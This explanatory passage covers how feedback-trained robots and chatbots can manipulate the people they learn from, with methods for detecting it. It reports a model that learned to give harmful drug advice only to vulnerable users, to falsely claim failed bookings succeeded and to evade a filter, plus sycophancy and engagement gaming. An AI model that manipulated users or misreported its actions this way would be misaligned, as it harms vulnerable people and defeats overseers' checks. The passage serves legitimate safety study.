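That figure depends on correct standard errors. A hundred deliveries to one resident give much less information about the population than one delivery to each of a hundred residents. If the operator has treated every delivery as independent and the true standard errors are three times as large, the gap is only 1.4 standard errors. A small gap doesn't prove that the robot is harmless either, because even with the original standard errors, a gap of 0.1 has a 95% interval from about −0.18 to 0.38.

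The gap could also come from the amount of noise in people's choices. An algorithm that assumes σ = 1 estimates each weight divided by the true σ. If the trained robot has a clearer menu and residents make fewer mistakes, σ might fall from 1 to 0.77, and an unchanged weight of 2.0 would look like 2.6. The estimates of all the other weights would also rise by 30%, so the operator should check whether the ratios between the estimates have changed.

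### Selection or manipulation

Even a real gap in the estimates doesn't show that the robot changed anyone. Suppose that under the passive policy the average weight on speed is 4.1 on floor A and 1.1 on floor B, and that each floor supplies records in proportion to its share of the residents. The overall estimate could then rise from 2.0 to 2.6 in two ways.

| | Passive policy | Trained policy: selection | Trained policy: changed behaviour |
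|---|---|---|---|
| Share of records from floor A | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| Estimated weight, floor A | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.7 |
| Estimated weight, floor B | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Overall estimate | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

With selection, everyone behaves as before, but the robot takes more of its records from people who like speed. The operator can correct for this by weighting the floors 30 to 70 again, which brings the estimate back to 2.0. The same correction leaves the last column at 2.6.

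Weighting works only for groups the operator has thought of. If the robot mostly visits the least patient people on each floor, the estimate for both floors will rise even though nobody has changed. It is better to assign the policies by lottery and have someone other than the robot measure the result. An interviewer draws at random from all residents, including those the robot never visited, and asks everyone the same questions. Residents talk to their neighbours, so the lottery should assign one policy to each whole building, and the operator needs a good number of buildings.

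If the interviewer finds a weight of 2.0 under both policies, the robot's higher figure came from selection or from the situations it saw people in. To separate these, the operator can compare the same residents under each policy. A resident who asks the robot for speed more often, but gives the interviewer the same answers as before, may be reacting to a lift that the robot keeps blocking. If the interviewer also finds 2.6, the robot has probably changed what residents want, although this could be because they tried fast delivery and liked it.

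The robot may go to floor A because that floor orders more parcels, or it may have learned to go there because it scores better when it concludes that people want speed. To find out which, the operator can swap the payoffs in simulation, so that quiet delivery earns 10 and fast delivery earns 1, and train the robot again. The residents' initial wishes are the same in both runs, so a robot with an unriggable learning process would reach the same conclusion on average. If its conclusion shifts towards quiet, the robot is steering what it learns.

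### Effects that an average hides

A robot may influence only the few people who are easiest to influence. Suppose it raises the weight on speed by 3 for 2% of residents and leaves everyone else's unchanged. The average rises by 0.06, which is 0.4 standard errors in the test above. If the operator looks at the 2% separately, the standard error of the difference is about 1 because there are far fewer records, but the effect is 3 standard errors.

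An operator who checks 50 groups will find two or three with gaps of more than 2 standard errors by chance alone, so it is best to name the groups in advance or confirm any finding on new data.

Williams and colleagues showed that training can produce this kind of targeting. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on feedback from other language models, which played users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. In each round, they trained the model towards the best-rated sixteenth of conversations and away from the worst-rated sixteenth.

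In one setting, the model acted as a therapist. Some users were "gameable", meaning they gave high ratings to replies that encouraged a harmful habit. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage the habit in those users and to behave appropriately with the rest. It told the two groups apart using stored profiles, which described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Each conversation contained only one reply from the model, so training with a short horizon didn't prevent the targeting.

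The researchers also compared two versions of the same user, a man who had gone three days without methamphetamine and was thinking of taking some to get through work. A model trained with 10% gameable users told him to take the drug if his profile showed dependence on the chatbot, but advised against it if the profile showed he was open to other ways of handling stress. Only the profile differed, so selection can't explain the result.

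The cue can be unrelated to gullibility. In another experiment, gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to target the gameable users even faster than when the profiles mentioned gullibility. When both groups began with identical messages and no profile, the model used the rest of the conversation to guess who was gameable. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others. An operator who checks only obviously vulnerable groups could therefore miss the group the system has learned to recognise.

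### Remedies that helped or backfired

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, mixing ordinary safety data into the training, reduced the harm only a little, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. But it improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks, so an operator who relied on the benchmarks would have thought the remedy worked.

The second was to have another language model filter out harmful conversations before training. This often helped, though none of the four versions was best in every setting. It backfired in a setting where the model had to make bookings with a tool that always failed. Without the filter, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. With the filter, it learned to talk users out of booking, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination. The filter's input included the failed bookings and instructions to look for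 hidden errors, but it often missed this subtler behaviour.

Standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language also missed much of the harm. When 2% of the therapy users were gameable, the trained model scored about the same on these tests as the original model. Williams and colleagues conclude that developers have to inspect conversations like those used in training, since other test questions may not contain the cues that trigger the behaviour. Reading the model's written reasoning was a poor substitute, because the reasoning usually presented harmful advice as good for the user.

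These experiments show that a model can learn to target a small group, but not how often this happens with real people. The researchers chose settings where they expected problems, and they acknowledge that a tool that always fails is unrealistic. They didn't test real users because that would have been costly and possibly unethical. Instead, they cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on feedback led language models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions.

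A later experiment offers a more systematic way to measure targeting. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, gave 15 language models the role of a company's assistant, sometimes with a hidden instruction to promote the option that the model would normally advise against. They also varied one sentence in the customer's message. For example, a customer might say that money was extremely tight, or that it was no issue. Write e for the share of replies that use the customer's situation to push the promoted option. The targeting effect is

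(e with goal − e without goal, vulnerable customers) − (e with goal − e without goal, other customers).

If the goal raises the share from 2% to 15% for vulnerable customers and from 2% to 6% for the others, the effect is 13 − 4 = 9 percentage points. The subtraction removes the effect of any pressure the assistant puts on everyone equally. An operator could use the same formula for a robot, with the trained policy in place of the goal and the passive policy in place of no goal.

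Fourteen of the models followed the hidden goal. The exception was GPT-6.1-sol, which promoted it in at most 2.1% of replies. Twelve models used customers' distress or money problems to promote the goal. Among the nine open-source models, the average targeting effect was 10.4 points for money problems and 6.7 for distress. It was −3.4 for customers who said they knew little about the subject, so the models exploited this group less than its comparison group. This is another reason to report each group separately.

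Jiang and colleagues wrote the customers' messages themselves and gave the assistant its goal through instructions, so their results don't replicate the finding that models learn targeting from feedback. Because they wrote the instructions, they could measure targeting by comparing the assistant's replies with and without the goal. An outside auditor who sees only the conversations can't make that comparison and has to recognise exploitative replies from the text. Language models without special training judged whether a reply was exploitative with an average accuracy of at most 62%. Detectors trained for the task reached 79% but did worse on kinds of vulnerability they hadn't seen in training.

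### What happened with real users

The best-known case with real users is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI saw that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

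The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, and in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. But the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. The two accounts don't show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

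The reason the tests failed is clearer. Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results. Users seemed to like the new version, and most of the company's other evaluations looked good. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release. The A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal used to train the update. A model that has learned to win approval without being more useful will do well on such a test. Operators should therefore judge a trained system by something that was not part of its reward, such as interviews with users some weeks later.

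A controlled experiment at Meta gives a better idea of what a reward for users' reactions can do. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a chatbot with different weights on the predicted chance of a "Love" reaction, a heart users can add to a reply. They then randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

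| Weight on Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

Users often give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly for no reason, and both trained versions asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. They may therefore have gained some of the extra hearts by creating the moments when people give them, much as a robot can change people's behaviour by changing their situation. Users may also have enjoyed the more cheerful tone, and the experiment can't separate these two explanations.

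The 28% increase is large enough to be convincing. Only about one reply in a thousand received a heart, so the 9.7% increase amounts to roughly 97 extra hearts per million prompts, or 2.1 standard errors. Han and colleagues calculated the standard error as though prompts were independent. If some users send many prompts and give many hearts, the true standard error is larger. A variance 50% higher would reduce the result to 1.7 standard errors, below the usual threshold of about 2.

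Companies use such tests routinely. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports seven-day A/B tests of chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, in which seven of eight new models increased engagement. The largest increase in depth of engagement was 19.4%. The tests involved many real users, but more engagement after a week could mean that the chatbot served people's wishes better or that it changed those wishes.

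*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines ratings of conversations that might undermine users' judgement, for instance by encouraging distorted beliefs. Users of Anthropic's Claude tended to rate such conversations favourably, which suggests that training on these ratings could reward the wrong behaviour. However, the ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. People who seek such conversations may also rate more generously, which would again be a selection effect.

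Developers have also begun to test manipulation on volunteers. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) extends tests Google published with Gemini 3 Pro to participants in the UK, the US and India, who discussed public policy, money or health with a model. It separately measures how often the model uses manipulative techniques and how much participants' beliefs and actions change. An operator needs both measurements, because a robot can try to influence people and fail, or influence them without using any technique an observer would call manipulative. But such tests don't measure whether the model learned from people's feedback to influence them.

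None of these studies tested a physical robot. A physical arm did learn table tennis from ten students, but the researchers fitted its reward to finished recordings and didn't study its influence on the students. Chatbot tests also leave out some of the ways a delivery robot could affect its evidence, such as blocking a lift or arriving when nobody is home to complain. An operator would have to check for those in the building.
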